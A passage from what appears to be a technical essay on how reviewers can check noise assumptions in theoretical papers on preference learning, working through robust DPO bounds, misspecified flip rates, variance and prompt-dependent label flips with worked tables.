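Reviewers next try a noise rate above one half, such as ε = 0.7. If the learner knows this rate, the corrected loss of robust DPO still works, since inserting 0.7 gives the same formula as reversing each label and inserting 0.3. However, the printed bound becomes negative, which is impossible for an error bound to satisfy. Replacing 1 − 2ε with its absolute value fixes this. If the learner assumes a rate of 0.3 when the true rate is 0.7, the procedure does not reveal the mistake. When the true share for A is 80%, the observed share is 38%, the correction turns it into 20%, and the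 policy learns a preference for B exactly as strong as the true preference for A.

### Finding noise in the constants

Some bounds contain no symbol for the noise because the author has fixed its value or absorbed it into a constant. A reviewer asked Xu and colleagues why they limit the total reward of a run to between 0 and 1 when each step can also earn up to 1. They answered that they need this limit so that C₀ can be a constant. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the total over H steps could reach H, C₀ could be at most 1/(2H). The number of comparisons needed for a given gap grows as 1/C₀², so a factor of H² would reappear in the bound.

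Robust DPO's bound omits the noise scale ω because Chowdhury and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with ω = 1. A learner who knows ω can restore it by dividing β by ω inside the logistic function. This changes the factor 1/(β · slope) to ω/(β · slope), with the slope recalculated for the smaller reward differences. If β times the largest allowed score is 1, the bound changes as follows.

| Noise scale ω | 1/slope | ω/slope |
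|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 42 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 400 |

As the noise scale ω increases, the bound first tightens, because less reliable choices reveal more about how strong a preference is. It then grows in proportion to ω, so no single constant works for every noise scale.

### Replacing the known rate with a wrong one

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the learner knows the flip rate and add that, in practice, they tune it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. A reader can check how much depends on this by inserting a wrong rate. In the running example with a true ε of 0.3, 62% of the labels favour A. With unlimited data, the corrected loss gives these results:

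| Rate the learner assumes | Corrected share for A | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.3 (true) | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.35 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.38 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.4 | 110% | none, because the loss has no minimum |

Overestimating the noise rate by 0.08 is enough to make the fitted difference infinite. The tolerance shrinks as the true rate approaches one half, and at ε = 0.49 an overestimate of 0.004 is enough. The learner therefore needs a more precise estimate of the rate as the labels become less informative.

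Cross-validation may not find the true flip rate. The held-out labels have the same noise, and accuracy on them depends only on which answer the policy ranks higher. Every assumed rate from 0 to 0.38 puts A above B, so they all give 62% held-out accuracy. In a real model, where pairs share parameters, accuracy will vary with the assumed rate, but the rate that maximizes accuracy need not be the true one.

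### Independent errors and tested noise levels

A theorem for random flips does not cover errors that someone chooses, so the reader has to check which kind of error a theorem assumes and how much of it the theorem allows. In remarks after their theorem, Im and Li discuss a setting in which at most N^c of N samples are contaminated, with c between 0 and 1. They expect a higher risk there because the analysis has to consider the worst arrangement of errors. For c = 0.9, the contaminated share is 40% of 10,000 samples, 25% of a million and 16% of 100 million. As in the theorem for R³M, the share tends to zero as the data grow, so an adversary who always corrupts 10% of the labels eventually falls outside this setting.

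Experiments should reach the noise levels for which a paper claims robustness. The theorem for robust DPO covers every ε below one half, and the IMDb test used 10,000 pairs at ε = 0.4. Under the factor (1 − 2ε)², those pairs are equivalent to about 400 clean ones. At ε = 0.49 they would be equivalent to only four, so success at 0.4 is no evidence about 0.49. Im and Li ran their tests up to 0.5, and their curves show where learning fails. The reviewer of Xu and colleagues also asked for a plot of performance against the noise in the comparisons, and they supplied one in which the noise parameter varied a thousandfold.

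This last check applies only to papers that offer experiments as support. NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers not to penalize theory papers for having none.

### A bounded variance with a vanishing signal

Chowdhury and colleagues remark that an estimator should have bounded variance as well as being unbiased. They consider the unnormalized robust DPO loss, which leaves out the division by 1 − 2ε and has the same minimum. For a given clean label, its variance over the flips is

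ε(1 − ε) · (L_A − L_B)²,

where L_A and L_B are again the ordinary losses on a label for A and a label for B. If the policy's scores are bounded, this variance is at most a constant divided by 4 for every ε.

The calculation is correct, but the bound stays finite at ε = 1/2, where learning is impossible, so bounded variance cannot measure robustness to flips. Robustness depends on how well the loss separates a good policy from a bad one, and leaving out the division shrinks the difference between their losses along with the variance.

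Take one policy with the correct reward difference of 1.39 in the running example and another with −1.39. On a recorded label for A, the unnormalized loss of the correct policy is lower by 1.39. On a label for B it is higher by 1.39. The correct policy's average advantage per label is therefore

(1 − 2ε) · (2p − 1) · 1.39.

The table compares this advantage with its standard deviation from one label to the next, which includes the annotators' own disagreement.

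| Flip rate ε | Average advantage | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Standard deviation after dividing by 1 − 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 1.38 | 0.12 | 6.9 |
| 0.49 | 0.017 | 1.39 | 0.012 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | undefined |

As the noise rate ε approaches one half, the advantage falls to zero while the standard deviation barely changes. Dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the advantage to 0.83 at every rate below one half, but it increases the standard deviation by the same factor, so the ratio of advantage to standard deviation is the same for both versions of the loss. Averaging over n labels multiplies this ratio by √n, so the number of labels needed is still of the usual order, 1/(1 − 2ε)².

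None of this contradicts the theorem by Chowdhury and colleagues, which correctly states the effect of label noise. The remark about variance would mislead only a reader who took it as a separate assurance.

### Replacing unequal flip rates by their average

Im and Li also write that the theorem would apply to samples with different flip probabilities if ε were set to the average rate, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the number of contaminated samples.

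To test this, suppose the labels on 10% of prompts are always reversed and the rest flip with probability 0.1. The average flip rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, far below one half. The result depends on which prompts make up the 10%.

If labels are reversed at random, independently of the prompt, then each label is wrong with probability 0.19. The data then have the same distribution as data with uniform flips at that rate, so Im and Li's remark is correct.

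Now suppose the 10% are the medical prompts. A rule that is right everywhere disagrees with 19% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong only on medical prompts disagrees with 9%. A flexible model with enough data will learn the second rule and choose the wrong answer on 10% of new prompts, however many labels it receives. If every label had the same 19% chance of being flipped, the theorem would give a risk close to zero for tight, well-separated clusters. Learning fails for the same reason in Angluin and Laird's example of two items with different flip rates.

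Im and Li analyse early training, when a model may not yet have separated medical prompts from others. Their picture of prompts as points on a sphere makes it possible to calculate what the first step does. Let the ordinary prompts whose right answer is "yes" gather around one direction and the medical ones around another, with the "no" prompts on the opposite sides. The first step moves the model along the average of the labeled positions. Ordinary prompts contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the correct direction, and medical prompts contribute 0.1 in the wrong one. If the two directions are at an angle θ, the model's score for the correct answer on a typical medical prompt is proportional to

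0.72 · cos θ − 0.1.

With uniform flips at 19%, the same calculation gives 0.558 · cos θ + 0.062. A positive score means the model chooses correctly.

| Angle θ | Uniform flips at 19% | Medical labels always reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 45° | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 80° | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 85° | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| 90° | 0.06 | −0.10 |

When medical prompts resemble the others, the correct labels elsewhere outweigh the reversed ones, and the average flip rate predicts the outcome well. When the two groups are more than about 82 degrees apart, the first step already moves the model toward the wrong answer on medical prompts. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the number of wrong labels, but the outcome depends on which prompts have them. The remark therefore needs a further condition, such as flip rates that are unrelated to the prompt's content.

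Averaging flip rates is sound in the case Nishimori and colleagues treat, where the rate depends on which answer the annotator chose, because presenting the answers in random order averages two rates on the same pair. It is not sound in the medical example, where the average combines rates from different prompts, because a correct label about cooking does not cancel a reversed one about medicine.

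In these informal remarks, Im and Li discuss how they expect the theorem to generalize, but they give no proof. They posted the first version of the paper on 1 October 2025, revised it on 14 October, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The text containing the remarks includes a note that it was reviewed on OpenReview, a peer-review platform, but it is unclear from the note and the dates whether a reviewer prompted the remarks.

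### What it is fair to ask of authors

A reviewer can always name a stronger kind of noise than the one a theorem covers. No learner can recover from an adversary who may change every label, so a reviewer who objects that a guarantee fails under arbitrary corruption is asking for something impossible. The same is true of a reviewer who asks for a guarantee when the flip rate is unknown and may be above or below one half. In its 2026 guidance, NeurIPS recognizes that theoretical results may need assumptions and tells reviewers to weigh them against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature.

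The authors in these records had a reasonable case for studying uniform flips in 2013, because even that problem was open and a result for a simple model can reveal which quantity governs the harder ones. The factor 1 − 2ε has been that quantity in most later work on flipped preference labels.

Reviewers can fairly ask a paper to show how its bound depends on the noise and to give a range of noise levels that is plausible for the intended data. Chowdhury and colleagues do the first in their abstract, which gives the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the rate of flipped labels. The data requirement grows with the square of this factor, so a flip rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 25.

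Meeting the second demand requires numbers from real datasets. For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the robust DPO bound requires 17 million clean comparisons before it falls below 1. At that flip rate, it requires about 420 million, compared with the 10,000 pairs in the IMDb experiment.
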